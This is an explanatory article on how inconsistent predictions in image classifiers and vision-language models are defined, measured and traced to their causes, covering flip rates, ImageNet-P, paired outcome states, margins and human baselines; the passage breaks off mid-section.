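# Inconsistent predictions in vision models: how they are detected, measured and traced to the model's own processing

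## What is an inconsistent prediction?

A computer vision model takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of the main object or a reply to a question. The model is inconsistent when it returns different answers for images that should get the same one. The standard example is a photograph and a copy shifted by one pixel, which look identical to a person. An image classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, usually gives both images the same label but sometimes gives the copy a different one. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found this for up to 30% of images in some tests.

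Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and answer in text, have the same weakness. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B two nearly identical pictures of a robot scene with slightly different exposures. The two replies were identical until one continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task", and they ended by predicting different actions. If both pictures have the same correct answer, an observer can know that at least one of the model's answers is wrong without knowing which.

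### Flips, errors and attacks

A flip is a change in the model's predicted answer between an original image x and an altered copy x′. If ŷ(x) is the model's answer for x, a flip occurs when ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x). The change counts as a flip whether or not the original answer was correct.

A flip can therefore be an improvement. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) asked a small VLM multiple-choice questions about pictures, then shifted the pictures and counted 694 answers that went from right to wrong and 618 that went from wrong to right. The net loss was only 76 correct answers, so someone who looked at accuracy alone would see a slight drop and miss more than 1,300 flips. They would also miss any flips from one wrong answer to another, which don't change accuracy.

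A model can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. A model that labels every picture "dog" never changes its answer. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) built classifiers whose labels stay the same when an image is shifted, at least when the pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. They then tested these classifiers on pictures mirrored top to bottom, which look quite different from the training pictures. One of the networks labelled fewer than 45% of the mirrored pictures correctly, but its labels still stayed the same under every shift tested.

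Adversarial examples are different again, because someone has deliberately altered the image after searching for a change that fools the model. Azulay and Weiss instead applied the same kind of one-pixel change to every image and counted how often the answer changed. Chaman and Dokmanić add that attackers usually keep the numerical change to the pixels small, whereas a shift too slight to notice can change the pixel values by a large amount, because it moves every edge and the pixels along an edge jump from dark to light.

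The same shift can serve either purpose, though. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) reports two figures for each model. "Consistency" is the chance that the answer survives a random shift. "Adversarial robustness" is the chance that it survives the worst of all the permitted shifts, so it can never be higher than consistency. When a paper claims that a one-pixel shift *can* fool a model on some share of images, it is worth checking whether the shift was random or chosen as the worst case.

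### What should stay and what should move

A function is invariant to a change if applying that change to its input leaves its output the same. For an image x and a classifier f, invariance to shifts means f(shift(x)) = f(x). A picture of a cat shows a cat wherever the cat is in the frame, so shifting the image should not change the label "cat".

Other outputs should change when the image does. An object detector draws a bounding box, a rectangle around each object it finds, and if the cat moves three pixels to the right, the box should move with it. The desired property is equivariance, which means that the output changes in the known way that the transformation requires, so that f(shift(x)) = shift(f(x)). *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks* (2021) describes a detector that represents each box by five numbers, which are the two coordinates of an anchor point, the width,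 the height and a confidence score. It treats the coordinates as equivariant and the other three numbers as invariant, so the three-pixel shift should change the horizontal coordinate by three and leave the other four numbers the same.

Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023), in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, write the general rule as f(g·x) = g′·f(x). Here g is the change to the input x, and g′ is the change that the output f(x) should undergo. Invariance is the special case in which g′ leaves the output unchanged. Ding and colleagues compare the rule with human sight, since someone who looks at a moved picture of a cat still recognises the cat and also notices the move.

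Convolutional networks, for years the standard design for image classifiers, are designed to use equivariance to achieve invariance. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. As *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains, shifting the input to one of these layers shifts the map of responses by the same amount. The network then averages each map over all positions, so the resulting numbers should not depend on where an object appears. In practice, most networks skip positions along the way to save computation, so this invariance is no longer guaranteed. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) reports that modern object detectors of several different designs are also sensitive to a shift of even one pixel.

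Strict invariance requires the equation to hold for every image and every shift. Azulay and Weiss distinguish this full invariance from partial invariance, which holds only for images that resemble those in the training set. A partially invariant network might be invariant on ordinary close-ups of dogs but not on a dog photographed from far away. Hardly any ordinary network is fully invariant, so researchers mostly count how often the equation fails.

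The property we want also depends on the question. Mirroring a picture horizontally should not change the answer to "Is there a cup?", but it should change the answer to "Which side is the cup on?" from "left" to "right". A model that gave the same answer to the second question for both pictures would be wrong about at least one of them.

### From the file to the answer

Software turns a picture file into an answer in several steps, and it runs all of them separately for the original and for the altered copy. A JPEG file stores a compressed description of the picture, and a program must first compute the grid of pixels from it, which is called decoding. The decoded picture may be thousands of pixels wide, but a typical classifier accepts only 224 by 224, so the program resizes the picture, computing each new pixel from several old ones, and crops it. Shifman and Weiss follow the usual protocol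 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by resizing each picture to 256 by 256 and then cropping it to 224 by 224. Decoding, resizing, cropping and colour conversion are together called preprocessing.

Shifman and Weiss also use the crop to create their one-pixel shift. They move the crop window one pixel to the right, which removes the leftmost column of pixels, adds a new column on the right, and moves the other 223 columns one place to the left. With three colour values per pixel, the network receives 150,528 numbers. Nearly all of these values occur in both crops, but in different positions.

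A convolutional network then slides its filters over the pixels, while a vision transformer, the main alternative, first cuts the picture into square patches. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) describes the standard method. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 picture yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The network flattens each patch into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a shorter or longer list called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position.

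A one-pixel shift affects all of these patches. Each loses a column of 16 pixels on one side and gains another on the opposite side, and the remaining pixels move over by one. Ding and colleagues point out that the network therefore performs different computations from the patches onward, even though the scene has not changed.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, each layer mixes information between tokens, an operation called attention, and then transforms each token separately. Each layer produces a representation, the list of numbers by which the network encodes the image. When no layer is specified, the word usually refers to the last representation before the answer, which Shifman and Weiss say typically contains between 512 and 2,048 numbers. Developers often take a pretrained network up to this point, called a backbone, and build classifiers for many different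 tasks on it. If a shift does not change the representation at all, no classifier built on it can flip. However, a large change in the representation does not always change the answer, as Wani and colleagues found in some VLMs.

A classifier's final layer computes a score for each label (1,000 for ImageNet) as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. The classifier then predicts the label with the highest score.

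A VLM takes more steps to produce an answer. Its vision encoder turns the picture into a representation in much the same way, but a connector then converts this into a form that a language model can process alongside the words of the question. The language model writes its reply one token at a time (in text, a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token becomes part of the input for those that follow. An early difference that looks harmless therefore changes the input for every later token, which is how "a new task" versus "another task" could lead to different actions in the robot example.

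Free text also makes flips harder to count, because two replies can be worded differently but give the same answer, such as "B" and "The answer is B". Jung and colleagues map each reply to the set of possible answers before comparing them. Wani and colleagues instead compute how probable each answer option is as a continuation of the question and take the most probable one, which avoids both differences in format and the randomness of generating text.

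### Scores and the margin

Either kind of model ends up ranking options, and a ranking has a winner even when the lead is tiny. The margin is the gap in score between the chosen answer and the runner-up. For the multiple-choice questions of Wani and colleagues, the score s(o | x) is the logarithm of the probability of option o given the image x and the question. If o* is the chosen option, then

margin(x) = s(o* | x) − max s(o | x), with the maximum taken over all options o other than o*.

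In an invented example, a model assigns a probability of 0.48 to "wolf" and 0.45 to "husky", so the margin is ln(0.48/0.45), or about 0.06. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, it is about 2.9. The answer flips only if another class's log-probability rises by at least the margin relative to the top class's. The disturbance needed is therefore very small when the two probabilities are nearly equal and large when they are far apart. A disturbance can also make the margin much smaller without flipping the answer, and a count of flips does not record this.

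To check whether flips are mostly near-ties, which would make them less alarming, Azulay and Weiss measured both the flips and how far the probability of the original top label moved on average. Shifman and Weiss cut 32 crops from one picture of a golf ball, each a little further to the side and all with the ball fully in view, and gave them to DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large collection of images. The probability of "golf ball" changed drastically over shifts of a few pixels, which a near-tie cannot explain, though this is a single example chosen to illustrate the problem.

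In generated text, too, inconsistent predictions tend to have small margins. Jung and colleagues measure the margin at each token as the probability of the most likely next token minus that of the second most likely. This margin uses plain probabilities, so its values are not comparable with those of the logarithmic margin above. In replies that had ended in a flip, they compared the model's prediction at each token for the original and the altered picture. The margin was below 0.3 at 93.0% of the 2,775 tokens where the predictions differed, and at 11.7% of the 88,071 tokens where they agreed.

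Despite this contrast, a low margin alone is a weak sign of divergence. Those percentages work out to roughly 10,300 low-margin tokens where nothing diverged and 2,600 where something did, so about four in five low-margin tokens showed no divergence. This is because agreeing tokens are so much more numerous overall.

### What makes the procedures opaque

These steps are opaque internal procedures, meaning that their effect on the answer cannot be determined from the input and output alone. They are not secret if the model's weights are public, because anyone can then print out every number at every layer. But from two pictures and their labels alone, one cannot tell whether the flip started in the resizing, the division into patches or one of the layers, or whether the scores were already so close that any disturbance would have changed the label.

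The phrase comes from *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (Arakelyan, 2024), a University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis that appeared online in 2025. The thesis covers models for language, images and knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things). Arakelyan distinguishes three sources of inconsistency: internal procedures, training data and the complexity of the task.

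On this account, a model's internal procedures cause inconsistent predictions when training has tuned its transformations to surface patterns instead of meaning, and no internal check catches the resulting contradictions. Training data causes them when some classes or topics are much more common than others, so that what the model learns about the common ones does not transfer to the rare ones. A task may also be too complex for the model, for instance because it takes many steps and an error at one step carries into the next. Arakelyan concedes that nobody can quantify how hard a task is for a given model, which makes complexity the hardest of the three to establish as the cause of a particular flip.

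The thesis uses "inconsistency" to mean more than flipped predictions. The term covers contradictory outputs, but also failures to generalise across similar tasks and wrong conclusions in particular contexts, which elsewhere would just be called errors. Its experiment on image classifiers uses adversarial attacks, so it tests changes found by deliberate search, not ordinary shifts.

The three sources can also act together. In the one-pixel case, the way the layers sample the picture makes a flip possible, while the training photographs affect which pictures flip. Azulay and Weiss found far more flips among images unlike those in the training set. Trying to assign each flip to a single source will therefore often be a mistake. Altering one step of the path while holding the others fixed, then checking whether the flip goes away, is more informative.

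## How is inconsistency measured?

To find out whether altering one step removes the flips, a tester first has to count them. The simplest way is to make one or more altered copies of each image and compare the model's answer for each copy with its answer for the original:

flip rate = number of pairs (x, x′) with ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x) ÷ number of pairs

Consistency is one minus the flip rate. A second measure counts images instead of pairs:

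image vulnerability = number of images with at least one copy that flips ÷ number of images

For a set of shifts, one minus image vulnerability is the adversarial robustness of Shifman and Weiss.

Suppose a tester makes 4 altered copies of each of 10 images, which gives 40 pairs. The model flips on two copies of the first image, one copy of the second and one copy of the third. The flip rate is 4/40 = 10%, and the image vulnerability is 3/10 = 30%. With K copies per image, vulnerability lies between the flip rate and K times the flip rate. It equals the flip rate if the model flips on every copy of each affected image, and K times the flip rate if it flips on no more than one copy of any image.

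### More copies, more vulnerable images

An image counts as vulnerable if the prediction flips on any of its copies, so testing more copies can raise the vulnerability but never lower it. If each copy flipped independently with probability p, the vulnerability after K copies would be 1 − (1 − p)^K, which approaches 100% as K grows.

Real flips cluster on the same pictures. Wani and colleagues gave the small VLM Qwen3-VL-2B eight shifted copies of each picture and measured a flip rate of 6.2%. If flips at that rate were independent, about 40% of the pictures would be vulnerable, meaning that at least one copy flips, but only 16.8% were. The vulnerable pictures flipped on about three of their eight copies on average.

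The number of copies per picture can also reverse a comparison between types of change. In the same tests, rescaling had a flip rate of 7.9%, higher than that of shifting. But each picture had only one rescaled copy, so the vulnerability to rescaling was also 7.9%, less than half that for shifting. With one shifted copy per picture, the expected vulnerability to shifting would have been 6.2%. For all types of change together, the flip rate was 7.9% and the vulnerability was 37.6%.

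Shifman and Weiss found the same pattern in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. When they raised the permitted shift from one pixel to nine, the flip rate rose from 5.5% to 8.4%, while the vulnerability rose from 13.6% to 30.2%. Longer shifts also change the image more, so the number of attempts doesn't account for all of the increase. Still, a vulnerability figure is hard to interpret without a list of the changes tested.

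### ImageNet-P and the mean flip rate

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) turned flip counting into a benchmark, ImageNet-P, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. From each picture in ImageNet's validation set, they generated sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of slight change. In one sequence the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, and in others it gradually brightens, rotates or tilts.

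Their basic measure is the flip probability, the share of neighbouring frames on which the model's answers differ. For a model f and m sequences of n frames each, made with one kind of change,

FP = number of cases with f(x_j) ≠ f(x_{j−1}) ÷ m(n − 1)

The two kinds of noise sequence have no natural order, so there Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each noisy frame with the clean first one.

Comparing neighbouring frames gives different results from comparing every frame with the original. Suppose the label changes at the eleventh frame of a 31-frame sequence and stays changed. Only one of the 30 neighbouring pairs contains a flip, so the flip probability is about 3%, but 21 of the 30 altered frames, or 70%, have a different label from the original. The flip probability therefore measures flickering well but lasting changes poorly.

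Some kinds of change are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each flip probability by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. They call the result the "flip rate", though elsewhere the term means the share of pairs that flip. The average over the ten kinds of change is the mean flip rate, or mFR. ResNet-50's mFR of 58.0% means that it flipped, on average, 58% as often as AlexNet. The undivided figures show how often a model actually flips. The smaller ResNet-18, for example, flipped on 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames as the picture changed size.

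Hendrycks and Dietterich also wanted to capture changes in ranking below the top label. Their top-5 distance compares the five highest-ranked labels for two frames and adds up how many places each label has moved. It is 0 if the lists are identical, 2 if the first two labels swap places and 12 if all five appear in reverse order. ResNet-18 averaged 3.6 between neighbouring frames on the size-changing sequences.

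The benchmark produced early evidence that stability and accuracy are separate properties. VGG networks, an older convolutional design, were less accurate than ResNets on heavily corrupted pictures, but their answers could be at least as stable on ImageNet-P. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network, made one VGG network more accurate on corrupted pictures but less stable on slightly changed ones.

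*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) still divides flip probabilities by AlexNet's, but *RobustART* (2021) averages the plain flip probabilities and puts a minus sign in front so that higher is better. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable.

### Flips that leave accuracy unchanged

If the correct labels are known, every pair of answers falls into one of five states, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name as follows in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*. The last column shows invented results for a test on 100 images, each with one altered copy.

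| State | Original | Altered copy | Label changes? | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip (h) | right | wrong | yes | 6 |
| Correction (r) | wrong | right | yes | 6 |
| Persistent error (s) | wrong | wrong | no | 11 |
| Changed error (w) | wrong | wrong | yes | 3 |
| Retained correctness (k) | right | right | no | 74 |

Accuracy is h + k = 80% on the originals and r + k = 80% on the copies. The drop in accuracy, h − r, is zero here because the harmful flips and the corrections cancel out. The flip rate, or the share of labels that changed, is h + r + w = 15%.

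The two accuracies and the flip rate together don't determine how many flips are harmful. If both accuracies are 80% and the flip rate is 15%, there could be anywhere from 0 to 7 harmful flips in 100 images. At 0, all 15 flips replace one wrong label with another. At 7, there are also seven corrections and one change from one wrong label to another. These cases would matter very differently to a user, so reporting all five states is worthwhile.

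Gains and losses also cancel in real tests. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tests models that locate items on a computer screen. Changing the screens' visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions (14.9%), 378 from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, but the net change in accuracy could not be distinguished from zero. These two groups account for all 698 flips, so the flip rate leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.

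Wei and colleagues calculated how precisely the number of flips can be estimated from accuracy. They ran 44 classifiers on ImageNet pictures before and after adding digital corruptions such as noise and blur. On average, 13.9% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Knowing just the accuracy for each class before and after corruption would have narrowed this share only to a range about 28 percentage points wide.

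Measuring consistency can't replace measuring accuracy either. *MM-R3* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models on both and found that the more accurate models were not necessarily more consistent. When asked to name an object hidden behind a mask, BLIP-2 and LLaVA 1.5M were comparatively consistent but had low accuracy.

### What the five counts leave open

Many systems use a classifier's answer only if its top probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise reject it or pass the image to a person. Altering an image can then cause a problem even if the predicted label stays the same, because the probability of a correct answer may fall below the threshold. A wrong answer that stays above the threshold is worse, because the system acts on it.

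Wei and colleagues use two images to show that the five counts may not reveal which of these happened. Both images belong to the same class, and the threshold is 0.8. On the originals, the model gives the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so both answers are right, but the system accepts only the first. On the altered copies, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. The system rejects the first answer, which is right, and accepts the second, which is wrong because the model gave another class 0.8.

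If the 0.9 image became the 0.6 copy, its right answer went from accepted to rejected, and the other image went from a rejected right answer to an accepted wrong one. If the 0.9 image became the 0.2 copy, its accepted right answer became an accepted wrong one, and the other image didn't change. Both pairings contain one harmful flip and one case of retained correctness, so the five counts are identical.

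Wei and colleagues then asked how much the counts establish in general. A laboratory might have every prediction for the originals and the copies, with the true class of each, but have lost the record of which copy belongs to which original. Any pairing within a class is then possible. The laboratory can work out the smallest and largest values of each quantity that these pairings would produce. Extra counts rule out some pairings and may narrow this range.

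Their theorem concerns two quantities. One is lost acceptance, the share of images that the model gets right both times but whose answer goes from accepted to rejected. The other is the average fall in the true class's probability among images that the model gets right both times. For both, the laboratory needs only the correct-correct count, which is the number of images per class that the model got right both times. Knowing all five counts doesn't narrow either range further.

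The proof starts with any pairing that agrees with the five counts, then swaps right answers among the originals and, separately, among the copies. These swaps leave all five counts unchanged, because each position that held a right answer still holds one and the pairs of two wrong answers are untouched. Repeated swaps can place any right answers from the originals opposite any right answers from the copies. Both quantities depend only on the pairs with two right answers, so the swaps can reach each quantity's smallest and largest possible values.

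An invented class of 10 images shows how the correct-correct count narrows the possible range of lost acceptance. The model gets 8 originals right, and the system accepts 7 of them. The model gets 7 copies right, and the system rejects 5 of them. From these totals alone, lost acceptance could affect between 2 and 5 images. If the model gets 6 images right both times, the range is smaller. The system rejects only one correct original, so it accepts at least 5 of the 6 originals. It accepts only two correct copies, so it rejects at least 4 of the 6 copies. At least 3 of the 6 images must therefore be accepted as originals and rejected as copies, so the range is now between 3 and 5 images.

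All five counts can help measure the share of images that go from an accepted right answer to an accepted error. In another example from the paper, the model labels one of three originals correctly and wrongly labels the other two A. It labels one of the copies correctly, wrongly labels another A with enough confidence for the answer to be accepted, and wrongly labels the third B with too little confidence. No image is labeled correctly both times. If the count shows one persistent error, the copy labeled A comes from an original labeled A. The correctly labeled original must then be the one whose copy was labeled B and rejected, so no accepted right answer became an accepted error. If the count shows one changed error instead, the copy labeled B comes from an original labeled A, and the copy with the accepted label A comes from the correctly labeled original.

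In practice, the ranges often stayed wide. Wei and colleagues examined 450 combinations of a model and a type of change. Using all five counts narrowed the range for accepted errors in 195 combinations, but a range of possible values remained in 301. For lost acceptance, a range remained in 422. Saving each prediction with an image identifier is therefore much better than saving only the totals. Wei and colleagues confirmed the theorem by listing every possible pairing in 19,200 small classes, but they disclose that language models helped develop and check the proofs and that no human has independently replicated the work.

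### Near-ties and changes in probability

A flip counts as one flip whether the model was torn between two labels or moved from near-certainty to a different label. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives an exact limit on what a flip implies. Let Δ be the list of changes in the model's scores between the original and the copy. If the answer flips, then

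margin(x) ≤ |Δ for the original top label| + largest |Δ| among the other labels ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The reason is that a runner-up can overtake only if the fall in the top score and the rise in its own score together cover the gap between them.

A flip therefore shows that the margin was small compared with the change in scores, which may itself have been tiny. The inequality holds for every classifier and image. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* notes that testing it on the same pairs would prove nothing, since it follows from the algebra.

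The second measure of Azulay and Weiss, the mean absolute change in probability, records the size of the change. If c is the top class for the original x, then

mean absolute change = average over all pairs of |p_c(x′) − p_c(x)|

One study tested networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, either cropping each picture or shrinking it and placing it on a black background, and then moved the crop or the small picture by one pixel. VGG16's flip rate was 6.2% with cropping and about three times as high, 18%, on the black background, while its mean absolute change in probability rose only from 0.038 to 0.06. On the black background, ResNet-50's flip rate was only slightly higher than VGG16's, at 20%, but its mean absolute change was 0.086. Networks with similar flip rates can therefore differ considerably in how much their probabilities change.

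The average also doesn't show how the change is spread across pictures. A value of 0.06 could mean that the probability changed by 0.06 for every picture, or by 0.6 for one picture in ten and not at all for the rest. Reporting the change separately for the pairs that flipped would distinguish these cases.

Probabilities are also hard to compare between models. Hendrycks and Dietterich left them out of ImageNet-P because models differ in calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a model with two labels lowers the probability of its predicted label from 0.90 to 0.60. Halving all the model's scores before converting them to probabilities turns this into a drop from 0.75 to 0.55. The predicted labels and the flip rate stay the same, but the measured change shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20.

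### Measuring the representation

Other measures compare representations e(x) instead of answers. The usual distances are the length of the difference, ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, and the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between e(x′) and e(x). Wani and colleagues use both for VLMs. But neither distance has a natural threshold, and a length of 100 may be large in one network and negligible in another.

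Shifman and Weiss get around this by retrieving the nearest neighbour. They take a set of 1,300 images from the same class as the test image and find the one whose representation is closest to that of the original. They then repeat the search with the shifted copy. If it retrieves a different image, they count the representation as changed. With one-pixel shifts, they found:

| Share that changed | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 |
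|---|---|---|
| Label, random shift | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Label, worst shift | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Nearest neighbour, random shift | 24.0% | 15.2% |
| Nearest neighbour, worst shift | 53.7% | 37.6% |

The four figures for DINOv2 come from the same model and the same size of shift, but the largest is more than fifteen times the smallest. In their abstract, Shifman and Weiss report that the representation changes significantly for about 40% of test images, which corresponds to the strictest of the four measures. This percentage is very different from the chance that a random one-pixel shift changes the label.

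Two images in the set can also be almost equally close to the original, so that a tiny shift in the representation is enough to change which one is nearest. This is more likely because all 1,300 images come from a single class and resemble one another. The test is still useful for a backbone, since a later classifier may depend on these small differences.

### How certain is a measured difference?

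Comparing each copy with its own original measures the change in accuracy more precisely, because it removes the variation between easy and hard images. In the 100-image example above, the standard error of the accuracy difference is 5.7 percentage points if we treat the originals and copies as unrelated samples, and 3.5 if we pair them. Wei and colleagues found that pairing cut the standard error by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by much less for photographs of printed pictures, which changed far more answers.

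The standard test for such pairs is McNemar's, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the harmful flips and the corrections:

χ² = (h − r)² ÷ (h + r), with h and r as counts

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Ten harmful flips and two corrections give 64/12, or about 5.3, while six of each give 0. The test measures change in overall accuracy, so a value of 0 is compatible with any number of flips.

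McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, but several copies of one image are not independent. Wani and colleagues counted 694 harmful flips and 618 corrections under shifting, using eight copies of each image. The formula gives 4.4 for these counts, which would be significant if the copies were independent. If all eight copies always changed together, the data would contain only an eighth as much information, and the value would be about 0.55. The correct value lies somewhere between these, and determining it would require the results for individual images.

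*GUI-Perturbed* reports no distinguishable change, but its pooled counts give a value of 4.8. The 4,680 predictions come from several models and several ways of asking, so they are probably not independent.

A simple remedy is to resample by image. The tester draws images at random with replacement, keeps all the copies of each image drawn, computes the flip rate and repeats this many times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. If all 4 flips in the earlier test of 10 images and 40 pairs had fallen on a single image, treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. Resampling by image would give 9.5, twice as much, because the test effectively contains only ten independent observations.

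As a related safeguard, Wani and colleagues repeated their tests on four separate sets of about 3,500 pictures. The flip rates had a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point across the sets. The right unit to resample also depends on the claim. Wei and colleagues resampled groups of related models to see how much their results depended on the choice of models, and resampled classes to see how much they depended on the choice of classes.

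### What each measure misses

The measures respond differently to the same event. The examples in this table are invented.

| Event | Accuracy | Flip rate | Mean absolute change | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top two labels swap, and the first falls from 0.46 to 0.45 | changes only if one of the two is right | one flip | 0.01 | may stay the same |
| The top label falls from 0.95 to 0.55 but stays on top | no change | no flip | 0.40 | may change |
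| One wrong label replaces another | no change | one flip | depends on the scores | may change |
| The representation moves without affecting the scores | no change | no flip | 0 | may change |

Image vulnerability is based on the same flips as the flip rate, but it counts an image only once, however often it flips. When a classifier's labels go straight to a user, the flip rate and the five states are probably the most informative pair of measures. Someone building new classifiers on a backbone has more reason to examine the representation.

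All of these measures except accuracy depend on the assumption that the copy should get the same answer as the original. Chou and colleagues redrew photographs in other visual styles and had people check 300 of the results. Only 86% had kept their meaning, so a different answer may have been right for the other 14%.

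## How can one tell whether the image or the model is responsible?

When an answer flips, the model is usually blamed on the grounds that the image's content is the same. This reasoning holds only if the change to the image neither removed nor added anything relevant to the question. If a crop cuts off the only cup in a picture, a model that switches from "yes" to "no" when asked whether there is a cup is correct.

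### How much the change removes

A cyclic shift keeps all of the image's information, because pixels that leave at one edge reappear at the opposite edge, and shifting the picture back restores the original. If the prediction flips after such a shift, lost information can't be the cause. Wani and colleagues used cyclic shifts. Wrapped pictures look artificial, though, so the flip rates measured on them may not carry over to realistic shifts.

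The black-background test of Azulay and Weiss comes close to the same guarantee, because both versions of the image contain the whole small picture. ResNet-50's prediction still flipped about three times as often in this test as when they moved a crop window, which does lose a few pixels. Lost pixels therefore can't be the main cause of such flips, although the black border may be unusual enough to cause some itself.

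A cyclic shift keeps every pixel but can still change the right answer, for example by moving a cup from the right edge of the picture to the left. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that questions about spatial relations are a partial exception to their premise. As a check, they altered 100 pictures from another set of visual questions in ways that can't move anything. Blur flipped 8.0% of the answers, JPEG compression 7.4% and noise 2.9%, while changes in brightness and contrast flipped at most 1.8%. They conclude that these flips can't reflect a change in the right answer. This conclusion is convincing for questions about position but too strong for blur, which can wipe out small print or a distant object.

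Moving a crop window by one pixel meets the premise less strictly, because the two crops differ by a thin strip at the border. Azulay and Weiss describe the difference as imperceptible and the objects as equally recognisable. They judged this by looking at the pairs rather than running an experiment, but it is hard to doubt for a crop that shows most of the picture.

Heavy crops and strong blur remove information, but the software settings don't show how much. The same increase in brightness can make objects easier to see in a dark photograph and make them disappear in a pale one. For changes like these, someone has to measure whether the altered image still contains enough information to give the right answer.

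### Resizing without the change

Many alterations also recompute the pixels, so a flip may come from that recomputation rather than from the change under test. To check for this, the tester can run an unaltered copy through the same steps, for instance by rotating it zero degrees with the same software, and count how often the answer still flips. The tester should also keep the text-generation settings constant, since random generation can change a VLM's answer even for an identical file.

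Wani and colleagues tested two changes that come close to this comparison. In the first, they shrank the picture and enlarged it again to its original size, which recomputed every pixel without moving anything. In the second, they shrank the picture and filled the space around it with a uniform background. The flip rate was 7.9% for the first change and 8.0% for the second. This suggests that resampling alone can produce about as many flips as making the scene visibly smaller.

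Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, found many crops that a network classified correctly until they moved the crop by one pixel or trimmed it by two. They had enlarged these crops to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying them, so resizing could have caused the errors. They got the same result with crops that were already that size, so resizing didn't cause the errors there.

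### Asking people

The most direct check is whether a change to the image also alters people's answers. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) requires that, in safety-critical systems, changes that don't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the model's.

To apply the rule, they need a scale for how much a change degrades a picture. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), a measure of image quality that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. The visual change is

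Δv = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

and they set it to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. A value of 1 means that all the visual information has gone.

About 2,000 online participants then saw each picture for a fifth of a second and decided whether it contained a car. Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of pictures for each of eight kinds of change, and five people judged each picture. From these judgments, they estimated the value of Δv at which human performance drops significantly for each kind of change. A model's performance should stay steady up to that value.

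They estimate two such limits, one for accuracy, which requires correct labels, and one for whether answers stay the same after the change, which doesn't. For added frost the limits were close, at 0.84 for accuracy and 0.91 for unchanged answers. For changes in contrast they were 0.77 and 0.28, so people's answers became less stable long before their accuracy fell. This is probably because some right answers became wrong while some wrong ones became right, as happens in models. The limit for unchanged answers is the better one for attributing flips, because beyond it people also flip unusually often.

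None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some missed by very little. With Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 kept 99.49% of its answers against a target of 99.6%. This shortfall of 0.11 percentage points is well below its standard error of 0.45. ResNet-50 failed because the test couldn't rule out a real shortfall, even though it didn't demonstrate one. Deciding between "car" and "not car" is also an easy task, on which few models are likely to make many mistakes.

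Human answers are also a noisy standard. No participant saw two versions of the same picture, so a "changed" human answer means that different people gave different answers, and people may disagree even about an unaltered picture after such a short look. Hu and colleagues allow for this by using the agreement between answers to original and altered pictures at the smallest change as their baseline, rather than perfect agreement, and testing whether agreement drops as the change grows.

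The effect also appears in a larger experiment by Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, which collected answers from 7,718 people for 14 kinds of corruption. With faint Gaussian noise, all 21 networks were more consistent than the people. This is weak evidence that people struggle with faint noise, because the comparison was again between different people's answers, whereas each network judged both versions. Showing the original picture to two separate groups would show how often people ordinarily disagree, and only disagreement above that rate would count as an effect of the corruption.

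Neither study covers shifts or crops, because VIF applies only to changes such as noise and blur that leave everything in its place. Srivastava and colleagues tested people on 40 pairs of crops in which a network classified one crop correctly and failed on a slightly trimmed one. They showed the two versions to separate groups of 20 people. The groups' success rates differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the network's confidence differed by 56 points.

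The 14.5-point difference for people may be mostly noise. If 70% of people recognise a picture, two groups of 20 shown the same picture will differ by chance by about 12 points on average. If the 14.5 points are an average of absolute differences, trimming the crops may have had almost no effect on how well people recognised the pictures.

### Who chose the pictures?

The network's 56 points are harder to interpret, since each pair was chosen for the test because the network had failed on one half of it. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this selection matters.

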